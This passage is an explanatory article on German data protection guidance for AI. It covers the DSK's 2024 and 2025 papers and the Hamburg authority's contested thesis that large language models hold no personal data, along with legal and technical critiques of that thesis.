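# German data protection guidance on AI: the DSK guidance of May 2024 and the Hamburg paper on language models

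## The authorities, the law and how a language model holds information

The Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) is the conference of Germany's independent federal and state data protection authorities. In May 2024 it published guidance for companies and public bodies on choosing and using artificial intelligence lawfully. The DSK's press release, *Künstliche Intelligenz datenschutzkonform einsetzen* (2024), presented the guidance as a kind of checklist, mainly for large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ten weeks later a DSK member, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (the Hamburg authority), argued in a discussion paper that LLMs store no personal data. The dispute that followed is about a definition in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which affects whether the law applies to the trained model itself or only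 to the text that goes into it and comes out of it.

### The conference and the weight of its papers

Eighteen authorities make up the DSK. The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) supervises federal bodies but few companies other than telecommunications and postal firms. The authorities of the sixteen states supervise the rest of the economy and their own states' administrations. Bavaria has two authorities, a commissioner for the public sector and the Landesamt für Datenschutzaufsicht for private companies. A firm in Stuttgart that introduces a chatbot therefore deals with the commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, and a firm in Hamburg deals with the Hamburg authority, although the same regulation applies to both.

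The Datenschutzkonferenz's rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung* (2023), give each state and the federation one vote. The two Bavarian members therefore share a vote, and the total is seventeen. This is consistent with a decision that the Datenschutzkonferenz (2025) minuted as 17 in favour, none against and no abstentions. Members try to reach consensus. If they cannot, a simple majority of the votes cast is enough, except for resolutions on data protection policy, which normally need twelve votes. Between meetings members can vote in writing, and silence then counts as abstention. An outvoted member may have its name and dissent printed in the published document.

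The rules distinguish several kinds of paper. A *Beschluss* (decision) states a position on how to interpret data protection law. An *Orientierungshilfe* (guidance) gives practical help to those who process data, manufacturers and the public. The AI paper of May 2024 is an *Orientierungshilfe*.

Such a paper does not strictly bind the DSK's own members. Under the rules, members "should" recognise a majority decision, and the German word, *soll*, usually marks a duty that admits exceptions. A stricter duty would be hard to reconcile with article 52 of the GDPR, under which each supervisory authority acts with complete independence, and no statute at present gives the DSK power over its members. A partial exception applies when German officials sit in the expert groups of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the EU's authorities agree common positions. There, they must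 follow any common German position reached under section 18 of the Federal Data Protection Act.

The DSK's papers do not bind courts either. Judges interpret the GDPR for themselves, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what it means. A company that follows DSK guidance can reasonably expect its data protection authority to be satisfied, but it has no guarantee. Departing from the guidance does not in itself break the law.

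The authorities know that this is a weakness. In their reform paper of 18 June 2026, *Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes*, the state authorities said that the DSK works mostly on an informal basis and called for binding majority decisions. Currently, a member with grave objections can exempt itself from a majority decision by an explicit, reasoned vote. The authorities rejected the charge that German practice is inconsistent, citing the small number of rulings by the Federal Administrative Court. This is weak evidence, since few rulings may only mean that few companies go to court. They attributed much of the remaining difference to peculiarities of state law. Those peculiarities cannot explain the dispute about language models, because the definition of personal data is the same in every state.

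On 10 July 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, adopted a more detailed bill that Hamburg's state government had initiated. Under the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* (2026), DSK decisions would bind only the members among themselves, and private parties could not sue on the basis of them. The explanatory notes list the interpretation of GDPR provisions and the assessment of new technologies as suitable subjects for such decisions. The question of whether an LLM contains personal data falls under both. Had the rule applied in 2024, nine of the seventeen votes could have settled that question, and the Hamburg authority would have had to apply the answer in its own supervision.

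Even then, authorities that disagreed might have issued non-binding guidance instead. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has warned of such a "flight" if only a *Beschluss* is binding.

The federal government welcomed the bill's aim but doubted its means, citing the authorities' independence under EU law and the constitutional limits on joint administration by federation and states. On 2 December 2026 the cabinet adopted key points for a more radical plan, which would move the supervision of business "as completely as possible" to the BfDI, as Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten*. The state authorities called the plan legally untenable and expensive. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln*, it would also write the DSK into the Federal Data Protection Act and give it a permanent office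 at the BfDI. The key points are two pages long and not yet a bill, but federation and states have agreed to complete a reform by the end of 2027. If the plan becomes law, a single authority will decide how German companies must treat language models, while the states will continue to decide for their own schools, ministries and town halls.

### Germany's seat at the G7 roundtable

The BfDI also represents Germany abroad, including at the Roundtable of G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities, which brings together the authorities of the G7 countries and the European Union. The DSK is not a member. *G7 DPAs define priorities for the coming year*, by the BfDI official Schlegel, describes the Roundtable's third meeting, held in Tokyo on 20 and 21 June 2023. That meeting produced the *Statement on Generative AI* (2023), in which the authorities held that existing law applies to generative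 AI. They asked what legal authority developers have for using personal information in training data, and called for measures that let people access, correct and erase their information. They also asked for safeguards against attacks that "invert" a model to extract or reproduce personal information from its training data. So they accepted that such information can be recovered from a model, but they did not say whether a model holds personal data when nobody is attacking it, a question on which the German authorities later disagreed.

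### What the GDPR covers

The GDPR applies only to personal data, which article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Information falls outside this definition if it does not relate to a natural person or if that person is neither identified nor identifiable.

Information *relates to* a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person, as the Court of Justice held in its 2017 *Nowak* judgment on an examination candidate's script. A library card number, say 4471902, relates to a person in the library's loan records because the entries beside it show what the cardholder has borrowed. If a random number generator printed 4471902 on a sheet of paper, a librarian could still look up the cardholder, but the sheet would contain no information about that person because the match is a coincidence.

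Whether the holder is *identifiable* is a separate question. The number contains no name, but the library keeps a register that links it to a name and address, so the holder is clearly identifiable to the library. The answer is less obvious for a stranger who finds a page of the loan records. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the test covers all the means that whoever has the data, or another person, is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. For the stranger, this depends on whether they could get the name from the library and whether anyone would go to that trouble. If the library destroys its register and nobody can reconstruct it by other means, the loan records still describe what some reader borrowed, but no one can tell which reader. The information is then anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply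 to it.

Almost anything one does with personal data is *processing*. Article 4(2) lists collection, storage, retrieval, use, disclosure and erasure, among other operations. Because storage counts, a person who keeps a file of personal data is processing that data, even if nobody ever opens the file.

The *controller* decides the purposes and means of the processing and has most of the duties. A company that sets up a chatbot to answer its customers is normally the controller for that use, even if another firm built the model. Each act of processing needs one of the six *legal bases* in article 6: consent, the performance of a contract, a legal obligation, the protection of vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh them. Developers who collect text from the open web can hardly ask everyone mentioned in it for consent, so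 they commonly rely on legitimate interests. Article 9 adds conditions for sensitive categories of data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation.

People whose data are processed have *data subject rights* against the controller. Article 15 lets them ask whether the controller processes data about them and obtain a copy. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected. Article 17 lets them demand erasure on certain grounds, for instance when the controller no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. These provisions work well for a customer database, where the controller can find a person's entry and show, correct or delete it, but a language model has no such entries.

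### From text to parameters

An LLM is a very large mathematical function that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next fragment. Developers build it from text that may total trillions of words, taken from websites, books, forums and program code.

Before training, a program called a tokeniser cuts this text into *tokens*, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. It then replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer word or a surname is usually split into several. "Mustermann" might become "Must", "erm" and "ann", and the same pieces also occur in words unrelated to the name.

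Each token's number picks out one row in a large table. That row, often several thousand numbers long, is the token's *embedding*. Tokens that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar embeddings. The network then passes the embeddings through many layers of calculation, which combine each token's numbers with those of the tokens before it, so "bank" is represented differently after "river" than after "savings". The last layer turns the result into probabilities for the next token.

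All the numbers that govern this calculation, those in the embedding table and those in the layers, are the model's *parameters*, also called weights. Large models have from several billion to more than a trillion of them. At the start they are random and the predictions worthless. Training shows the network a passage, compares its prediction at each position with the token that really comes next, and changes the parameters slightly so as to make that token more probable. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that make the following sum small over the whole body of text:

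L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to that token given the ones before it. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01, that position adds about 4.6 to the sum; at 0.9 it adds about 0.1. Developers repeat the adjustment over a very large number of passages, then usually train the model further on examples of good answers so that it replies to questions instead of continuing them.

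To produce text, the trained model computes probabilities for the next token. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The model file contains neither the training text nor an index to it. All that remains of a training sentence is its contribution to small changes in a great many parameters, which countless other sentences also changed.

A language model still retains information from its training text. Many texts mention that the former chancellor Angela Merkel was born in Hamburg, and a well-trained model will give "Hamburg" a high probability after the words "The birthplace of Angela Merkel is". Nobody could point to the place in the model's file that holds this fact, as they could in a database, but anyone with access to the model can retrieve it with one question. For a person whom the training text hardly mentions, the same mechanism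 may produce a plausible but false birthplace, based on general patterns about names and towns. A user often cannot tell from the answer alone whether it reflects a fact in the training text or only such patterns.

*Memorisation* means that a model retains particular training content and can output it again. The content may be a passage word for word, such as a poem or an email signature with a telephone number, or a fact in changed wording. *Extraction* means obtaining training data from a model. One way is to use the model's outputs, for example by entering the beginning of a document and letting the model continue, or by sampling thousands of answers and searching them for names and addresses. Someone who has the parameters can also work on them directly and measure, for instance, how low a probability the model assigns to a given sentence. The effort required for extraction varies, and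 effort also matters under Recital 26, so lawyers on both sides have taken an interest in the technical literature.

### Model and system

In this dispute, "AI" can mean either a model or a system. An *AI model* is the trained network, which consists of the parameters and a description of how to calculate with them. An *AI system* is the whole product around the model, with an interface, standing instructions, filters, stored conversations and often a connection to other sources. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction and treats models as components that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems.

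In many systems, a search program finds passages in a document store and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If a company's chatbot prints an employee's private address, the address may come from such a document, the user's own question, a web search or the model's parameters. The remedy depends on the source. The company can delete a document from the store in seconds. It can also install a filter that suppresses the address in every answer, but the filter is part of the system and doesn't change the model's parameters. A developer who wants to remove the effect of a training text from the parameters must train the model again without that text or use editing methods whose success is hard to prove.

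It is undisputed that personal data pass through AI systems, since users type in names and answers contain them. The dispute is about whether the model itself, a file of parameters on a server, contains personal data.

Suppose a firm downloads a model with freely available parameters but has not yet used it. If the file contains personal data, storing it already counts as processing them. The firm needs a legal basis, and perhaps an additional ground under article 9, since the training text will have included statements about people's health and religion. Anyone mentioned in that text could ask the firm for access to their data and might demand erasure, even though nobody can locate the relevant entry in the file. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, the firm must also consider whether it may keep the model. If the file contains no personal data, storing it has none of these consequences.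 The firm's duties under the GDPR then begin when somebody enters personal data or the system outputs them, and a breach in training remains a matter between the developer and the responsible authority.

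## The DSK guidance of May 2024, step by step

The DSK's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), a fifteen-page paper dated 6 May, addresses organisations that want to use AI, such as a company that buys a chatbot for its customer service or a town hall that wants to draft letters with one. It addresses developers only indirectly, as the German authorities expected their advice on choosing products to affect how developers design them. The paper largely leaves out the training of models. The DSK's AI task force, under the commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate, wrote the text while it was also examining ChatGPT.

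The guidance follows the stages of an AI deployment, with twelve points on design and selection, eight on implementation and four on use. Many of these points repeat duties that apply to any software. Others require an organisation to make a choice it might otherwise leave to the vendor or its employees.

### Choosing an application

The organisation must first define the purpose of the AI system. Most of the legal bases in article 6 permit processing only if it is necessary for a particular purpose, and the organisation can't judge whether a chatbot needs to see customers' letters without knowing what the chatbot is for. A public body must also check that the purpose falls within the tasks the law assigns to it.

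The organisation then has to look for a legal basis for each step of the processing. Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot to summarise complaints. Its staff enter the letters, the software sends them to the provider's servers, and the insurer stores the summaries. If the provider also trains its model on the letters, that is a further step with a different purpose, and the legal basis for handling complaints does not automatically cover it. The DSK refers readers to a discussion paper by the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg for the possible legal bases, rather than working through them itself.

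Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In the DSK's example, an AI system breaches this rule by evaluating all the applications for a job and sending out the interview invitations itself. Even if the software never formally rejects anyone, applicants who aren't invited lose the chance of the job without a human having looked at their files.

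Having a human make the final decision does not necessarily cure the breach. That person must have real discretion, and the DSK says staff shortages, time pressure and opaque reasoning must not lead people to adopt results unchecked. A recruiter who has one afternoon to confirm four hundred rankings probably fails this test. This strict approach matches the Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, under which a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it. German public authorities face even tighter limits and may issue a fully automated administrative act only where a statute expressly allows it and the law leaves them no discretion.

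The choice between a closed and an open system is more disputed. Under the DSK's definition, a closed system runs in a sealed-off technical environment for a small group of users. They keep control of inputs and outputs, and the provider does not train on their data. An open system is available to anyone over the internet, for example through the provider's cloud. Inputs to an open system leave the organisation's protected area, may appear in answers to other users, and often go to countries outside the EU. The system may also search the web and so link a name to data that had none. The authorities therefore prefer closed systems.

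In *Missed opportunity*, a commentary for the firm Bird & Bird, the lawyer Lölfing doubted that openness is the right criterion, because the risk depends on how an organisation implements a system and what internal rules it sets. The objection has some force, because the DSK's definition combines features that don't always occur together. A business subscription to a cloud chatbot may exclude training on inputs and keep each customer's data separate, but still run on the provider's machines. The DSK does not say which category such a subscription belongs to, although in a later passage on cloud providers it assumes that such services can be lawful. The reasons behind the DSK's preference are still sound. However a system is classified, a buyer can ask where inputs go, who can read them and what the provider does with them.

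An organisation buying an AI product can often switch off training on its inputs. It should find out whether the provider uses inputs and outputs for training, whether the provider states this clearly, and whether customers can refuse. If they cannot refuse and personal data are involved, the organisation needs a legal basis for the training as well, so the DSK favours products that do not train on this data. Stored prompt histories are also a problem when several employees share an account and can read one another's questions. Users should be able to decide whether the system keeps their history.

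### Putting it into service

The organisation's duties depend on its role. If it runs the application on its own servers for its own purposes, it is normally the sole controller. If it uses a provider's cloud service for its own purposes, the provider is often a *processor*, which handles data on the controller's behalf under a contract that article 28 requires. *Joint controllers* decide together on the purposes and means of processing, or take decisions that complement each other so closely that the processing would be impossible without both. The DSK gives the example of several organisations that train one application on their different data sets. An organisation can be a joint controller even if it has no access to the data. Joint controllers still need a legal basis for the processing, and a separate one for passing data to each other.

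Lölfing would have liked the DSK to clarify a common case, whether a customer who lets the provider reuse its data for training becomes a joint controller of that training. The DSK's criterion supports either answer, because the provider could not train on those data without the customer's agreement, but the customer usually has no say in what the provider trains or why.

Before processing begins, the organisation must assess the risk. If the risk is likely to be high, article 35 requires a *data protection impact assessment*, a documented analysis of the dangers to the people concerned and the measures against them. The DSK expects many AI applications to need one and refers to the authorities' lists of processing that always does. Lölfing goes too far in complaining that these lists do not help identify high-risk AI systems. The DSK's 2018 list for the private sector includes AI that steers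 interaction with people or evaluates personal aspects of them, which would cover many customer chatbots. However, the list gives little help with an internal writing assistant.

Employers should also provide accounts and devices for work with AI. The DSK assumed that employees in many companies and authorities were already using AI tools on their own initiative, and if they do so through private accounts, the provider can build profiles of them. Unless the application runs on the employer's own servers, the account should not contain an employee's name but use an address such as a department's. If the provider asks for a mobile number, the employer should supply the phone. From the first day, the settings should prevent training on inputs and the storage of prompts beyond the session.

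### Everyday use

A prompt can be personal data even after an employee has removed the names. The DSK's example is a request to draft a job reference, in the satisfactory range, for a customer adviser at a particular car dealership. German employers write such references for departing staff, and the wording expresses a grade. Anyone who can tell which company sent the prompt, and when, may be able to work out who was leaving and what the employer thought of that person's work. Under the identifiability test, the details that identify a person may be outside the text of the prompt, in the account data and the time of the request.

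A prompt without personal data can still produce an answer that contains personal data. For example, a football coach who asks for the best players for the next match will receive names without having typed any. The user may then need a legal basis for the output. The organisation must also inform the people concerned, at least if the question was aimed at a person or the user wants to process the answer further. The DSK sees no problem with a question about two novels by Hermann Hesse, because the answer contains no data about living people.

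Users who process the sensitive categories of data in article 9 also need one of that article's exceptions. Even data about regular visits to a particular church fall into these categories. According to the DSK, a doctor's practice that uses AI to detect skin cancer early can rely on the exception for medical diagnosis, together with the treatment contract, if the AI meets professional standards and is approved as a medical device. Otherwise the patient can give explicit consent after an explanation of how the application works. Lölfing objected that the GDPR contains no condition about medical devices. The wording of article 9 supports this objection, but the exception covers only processing that is necessary for diagnosis, and a practice would struggle to show that it needs an unapproved diagnostic tool.

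Users must check results about people before using them further, because false personal data can make that use unlawful. Using a correct result can also be unlawful. In the DSK's example, an AI application recommends men for a vacancy based on a company's past successful job applications. The statistics may be accurate, but following the recommendation would violate the General Equal Treatment Act, and the company would lose its legal basis for processing the applicants' sex.

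### The model itself

On most of these points, the guidance concerns data that people put into a system or get out of it. In a few places, it also addresses the trained network.

The clearest of them is paragraph 6, in the passage on uses that involve no personal data. The DSK first describes a geological office that reassesses old maps of mineral deposits. The maps show no residential areas, and data protection law does not apply. In paragraph 6, a company's developers ask an LLM chatbot to find a bug in program code that contains no personal data. The DSK adds that the company must still check whether it may be processing personal data because of a personal reference *in the AI model*. Since the code contains no such data, this leaves the model's parameters. If they contain personal data, and if running the model counts as processing that data, the GDPR applies to every use of the model.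 That would include asking for a haiku, although the DSK lists a haiku among its examples of harmless output without repeating the reservation.

Paragraph 7 applies the same concern to buyers, who should ask whether the developer trained the application on personal data, whether there was a legal basis for doing so, and to what extent the application itself relates to identifiable people when it is used. According to paragraph 8, organisations deploying AI usually have no influence on any of this, but those that act as controllers must still ensure that mistakes in training do not affect their own processing.

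The passage on data subject rights assumes that these rights may extend to the model itself. Correction must be possible in an AI application, and the DSK suggests correcting data or retraining the model, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Erasure must make it permanently impossible to restore the link to the person. According to paragraph 29, the easiest remedy, an output filter, does not generally amount to erasure under article 17, because the data that lead from a certain input to a certain output could still be available to the model in a form that relates to a person. A filter can still protect people by preventing some outputs.

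Lölfing read this passage as permission to erase by filtering, but paragraph 29 provides the opposite. The lawyers Schott and Bauer read it correctly in *Germany*, a commentary on the guidance.

In these paragraphs, the DSK writes that a personal reference "may" exist in the model and that data "could" remain available, and it leaves the buyer to establish the extent. It never states that language models contain personal data. However, it requires a check for such data and refuses to recognise filters as erasure, which would make little sense if the authorities thought a model could not contain any. The guidance thus leaves the question open but obliges organisations to treat personal data in the model as a real possibility. The Hamburg authority later concluded that data subject rights can concern a system's inputs and outputs but not the model.

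The guidance gives no criterion for deciding when a model itself counts as personal data. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Rechtsgrundlagen im Datenschutz beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024), to which the guidance refers for legal bases, later offered one in an updated version dated 17 October. According to JD Supra's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the commissioner holds that a model could itself count as personal data if it is open to *model inversion*, the kind of attack the G7 authorities had warned about, or to *membership inference*, which reveals whether a particular record was part of the training data. An expert can test for these weaknesses, but the criterion is of limited use to a company that can only access the model through a chat window.

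### Can a deployer do what the guidance asks?

Lawyers who advise companies disagreed about how useful the paper was. In *AI implementation & data protection regulation*, the firm White & Case found practical advice in it on reducing the risks of AI. Schott and Bauer thought the authorities were reluctant to be specific and saw no definitive solution for erasure, but expected later versions to fill the gaps. Lölfing considered it mostly a summary of what anyone with a basic knowledge of the GDPR already knows. That criticism is fair for the guidance on the model, where the DSK requires a check without explaining how to do it or what would allow a company to conclude that the GDPR does not apply. But it is too harsh on the advice about accounts and prompts, which an employer can put into a staff manual almost unchanged.

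A deployer can rarely find out for itself how a developer trained a model. The DSK therefore makes information a condition of purchase. Developers have to supply documentation, and a cloud provider acting as processor must help the controller to fulfil people's rights. The provider's duty covers the data it handles for its customer, but not the data it used earlier to train the model for its own purposes. A large company may obtain more by contract, but a small dentist's practice will have to accept the standard terms.

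The demands on deployers have since grown. *Künstliche Intelligenz & Datenschutz* (2025), a guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom, tells companies that a provider's assurance of lawful training is no longer enough since the EDPB's opinion of December 2024. They must make their own enquiries, in more depth where the risk is higher, and document why they consider the training lawful. They cannot ignore a finding against the model by a court or authority. This at least replaces the impossible task of proving how someone else trained a model with a duty of reasonable care.

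Correction is harder. Lölfing thought providers were unlikely to retrain or fine-tune a model because one person complained, given the cost. He preferred the approach of the Austrian authority, which emphasises telling people that LLMs can produce false statements about them. The DSK had already noted that many providers tell users not to rely on the answers, but that a person still has a right to correction if the data about them are false. This is legally convincing, since article 16 makes no exception for controllers who admit that their data may be wrong, but it does not give the deployer any means of changing someone else's model.

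The authorities had announced that they would update the guidance for new developments. In late November 2026, the DSK's list of its guidance still showed no successor to the May 2024 version, although it links other outdated papers to their newer versions. More specific advice came in separate papers.

### What the DSK added for developers in 2025

On 17 June 2025 the DSK (2025) announced guidance on technical and organisational measures, this time mainly for makers of AI systems. *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen bei der Entwicklung* (2025) divides a system's life into design, development, introduction, and operation with monitoring. For each phase it applies seven protection goals that German authorities also use for other software: data minimisation, availability, confidentiality, integrity, transparency, the ability to intervene, and *unlinkability*,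 which means keeping data from being combined for other purposes.

Much of the advice concerns what a developer can do before training, because intervening afterwards is difficult. If the developer has to tell people that it has collected their data, it should leave them enough time to exercise their rights before training begins. It must not collect text from websites whose operators clearly object to such use, for instance in a robots.txt file, which contains instructions for automated visitors. If two kinds of model perform well enough, it should prefer the one it can retrain faster after an erasure request. It must also test whether the finished model repeats training data, both under attack and when an ordinary user's input happens to trigger it.

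The 2025 text is more definite than its predecessor about the model itself. The DSK states that neural networks trained on personal data *can* themselves relate to people, and that a model may contain or reproduce personal data only where its purpose requires this. Developers who distribute a model must consider the personal data that may be passed on with it. A *k-nearest-neighbour* program, for example, clearly needs its training data to work, because it classifies a new case by comparing it with stored examples. For LLMs, where the presence of personal data is less visible, the DSK presumes that a model as a rule "contains" (the quotation marks are the DSK's) a piece of information, at least if the information was in the training data and also appears in an output.

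This rule is workable but imperfect. A model may guess a correct statement about an unknown person, or repeat it from the user's prompt, even if the same statement also occurred in training. The words "as a rule" allow a developer to show that this happened. A person who asks for erasure will find it harder to show that the statement came from training, because normally only the developer can inspect the training data.

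If the presumption holds and the person has a right to erasure, the developer must normally train a new model without the data or use *machine unlearning*, a group of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from an existing model. It must then show that the model no longer reveals that the data were part of its training. Input and output filters are only a stopgap. The DSK notes elsewhere that training runs commonly last months, so a developer with a steady stream of requests could hardly start a new run for each. Developers would therefore have to rely on filters for long periods while requests accumulate, unless unlearning becomes reliable enough to replace retraining. The law's exceptions to the right to erasure still apply.

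The authorities now ask for less when personal data must be corrected. A false output about a person must not recur, but it is enough to filter and correct the answer before the user sees it. This partly addresses the complaint about the cost of fine-tuning, since the company that operates the system can install such a filter itself.

However, the paper does not resolve the problem that troubled deployers. It expressly excludes the legal questions of collecting training data from the web and cases where a company builds a third party's model into its own system. The DSK's third AI paper, from October 2025, gives advice on RAG systems. A company that builds a customer chatbot on another firm's LLM can use the 2025 measures as a list of questions for the vendor, but they do not tell it what to do if the vendor refuses to answer.

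## The Hamburg paper: the argument that language models store no personal data

The Hamburg authority published its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, on 15 July 2024. The DSK had left open whether a model can contain personal data. The Hamburg authority answered that an LLM does not, and put forward three theses:

1. Storing an LLM is not processing under article 4(2) of the GDPR, because LLMs store no personal data. The GDPR still applies to personal data that the surrounding AI system processes, above all in its output.
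2. Data subject rights cannot therefore concern the model itself. People can claim access, rectification and erasure for the system's input and output.
3. Developers who train an LLM on personal data must comply with the GDPR. If they fail to do so, this does not make it unlawful to use the model in an AI system later.

Denmark's data protection authority had taken a similar view in October 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results. David Rosenthal, a lawyer at the Swiss firm VISCHER, observed in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) that most specialists assumed the opposite without much discussion. Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg commissioner, defended the theses in a September 2024 editorial, *Hamburger Thesen zum Personenbezug von Large Language Models*. He argued that they direct data protection to where it works best, the training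 of models and the use of AI systems, and denied that they weaken it. He also said that the authority had deliberately published them as a discussion paper and accepted the risk of being refuted.

### What the theses mean in practice

A company that runs an LLM on its own server would benefit most from this argument. According to the Hamburg authority, storing the model file has no relevance under data protection law. The company must still be able to fulfil people's rights regarding input and output. It should also adopt the developer's safeguards against extraction and add its own, such as filters. But in a footnote the authority doubted whether extractable records are personal data, which makes the purpose of the safeguards less clear.

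A company that fine-tunes a model should use as little personal data as possible and prefer synthetic data, which a program generates. If it does use personal data, it needs a legal basis. After fine-tuning, though, the first thesis applies again. Suppose a clinic lawfully fine-tunes a model on its patients' letters and gives the model to a software firm. On the Hamburg view, the clinic has not passed on any personal data, even if the model can complete some of the letters word for word. The authority did not discuss such a case, but its first thesis makes no exception for it.

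The second thesis matters most to the people whose data is involved. In the authority's example, someone enters their own name into a company's chatbot and receives false information. They can demand that the company correct the data in the input and output or, where the conditions are met, erase it, but they cannot demand a change to the model. If the model gives the next user the same false information, the company can only suppress it with a filter, which the DSK does not generally accept as erasure.

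### From tokens to people

The authority's argument begins with the tokeniser, which splits the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. None of these fragments is specific to Mia Müller. "Ogen" also occurs in *personenbezogen* ("relating to a person"), and "gel" can become *gelb* ("yellow"). According to the authority, the model keeps only relations between such fragments, for instance that "Mü" is followed more often by "ller" than by "he", as in *Mühe* ("effort"). In its view, training turns the texts into general patterns and the references to particular people are lost, so a later sentence about Mia Müller is newly created rather than copied from something stored.

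It is true that no single token refers to anyone, but the same holds for the letters in a personnel file. Rosenthal objected that the authority had missed the wood for the trees, since information can lie in a combination of parts that are meaningless on their own. A defender could reply that a personnel file preserves the order of its letters, while a model stores only probabilities. However, probabilities can fix an order almost as firmly. The probability that a model produces a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

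p(x_1, …, x_n) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1})

If a model gives each of the eight tokens in the Mia Müller sentence a probability of 0.9 after a certain question, it will produce the exact sentence in about 43 per cent of attempts. A model that had learned only general German and gave each token a probability of 0.01 would produce it once in 10 quadrillion attempts. The first model has retained the sentence, even though it, like the second, stores only relations between tokens.

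The authority also described the embeddings as the LLM's learned "knowledge", which is technically too narrow. The embedding of "ller" is the same in Mia Müller and Thomas Müller, and the layers above it compute what is likely to follow each name. Rosenthal therefore criticised the authority for examining only one of the many levels at which a model holds information. The authority did mention the billions of parameters, and it could correctly answer that the numbers in the layers are no easier to read than those in the embedding table. But numbers that a human cannot read may still contain information about someone.

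The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, examination answers, a legal memo on an applicant's right of residence, vehicle identification numbers and strings that record a user's advertising preferences as information that can be personal data. The Hamburg authority concluded from these cases that personal data must have a targeted association with a person. A vehicle identification number identifies one car and leads indirectly to its owner, but the fragments "Mü" and "ller" don't lead to anyone. On this reasoning, if a model's contents do not *relate to* anybody, it doesn't matter whether a person is identifiable or what means a company or an attacker has to identify them.

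This argument goes further than the case law. Under *Nowak*, information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose *or* effect. The digits of an identifier such as a vehicle number describe nobody, so it needs a function that connects it to someone. A statement about a named person's birthplace relates to that person through its content, whatever its purpose. The authority compared whole identifiers with fragments of words, but it should have compared them with statements that the model can produce. Its conclusion follows only if no such statement survives training, which is a factual question that cannot be resolved from the case law.

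The example points to a real difficulty, because many women are called Mia Müller and a model may have merged statements about several of them. Rosenthal replied that it is enough if the recipient assigns the information to a particular person, as everyone does when they read the birthday of "Donald Trump" and think of the politician rather than an American oncologist with the same name. This works for famous people, but a reader who sees a common name without further context may have no particular person in mind, and the output may then identify nobody.

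### Encryption and lossy storage

The Hamburg authority rejected some critics' comparison of a model to encrypted text, which remains personal data for anyone who has the key. Encryption assigns exactly one ciphertext to each plaintext, and the right key restores the original completely, but no key can restore an LLM's training data. Rosenthal agrees that most details disappear in training, and that usually only information that occurs often or is specific enough survives.

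But this only proves that a model cannot contain *all* its training data. A JPEG of a scanned CV also discards detail, and no program can recover the original scan exactly, yet the applicant's name and career remain legible. Rosenthal used the same CV to answer the related objection that one sees only numbers in a model. The same is true of the image file until an image viewer turns the numbers into a picture. With an LLM, the prompt and the calculation turn the numbers into text.

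On the Swiss law blog datenrecht.ch, David Vasella conceded the difference from encryption but doubted that it matters. He gave the example of ChatGPT correctly naming Adrian Lobsiger when asked who Switzerland's data protection commissioner was. Vasella argued that it hardly matters whether a model stores this statement as plain text or in a very indirect form, as long as it can output it.

Three researchers in Tübingen, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), went further in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*. They argued that information can be personal data under the GDPR whatever its format, and even if it is inaccurate. They also objected to the Danish comparison of models to a statistical report, because nobody can type a name into such a report and get back facts about that person.

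Their fourth argument was an experiment with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. The model completed a sentence about the last name of the US president with "Trump". The researchers then used an editing method to change the parameters so that it answered "Macron". Its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same, but when they asked about the president in different words, it still answered "Trump". The Hamburg authority had written that nobody can make targeted changes to the parameters without risking the functioning of the whole model. The edit shows that such changes are possible, at least for one fact, and therefore that the fact depended on the parameters. It also shows how hard it would be to correct or erase a fact reliably. The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary people, because the researchers deliberately chose one of the best-known names in the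 world.

The authority cited an experiment that partly supports and partly undermines its position. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, strengthened an internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge until a chatbot talked about little else. This illustrates the side effects of tampering with a model. But the researchers could strengthen the pattern only because they had found something inside the model that corresponded to one particular bridge.

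### Does the prompt decide?

Rosenthal rejects the Hamburg thesis without adopting its opposite. He starts from the *relative approach*, under which whether information is personal data depends on who has access to it and what means of identification they are reasonably likely to use. He finds this approach in the Court of Justice's judgments on IP addresses and vehicle numbers. With an LLM, the prompt is one of these means. In his view, the model contains no personal data for someone who has no means of extracting it and no reason to look for one.

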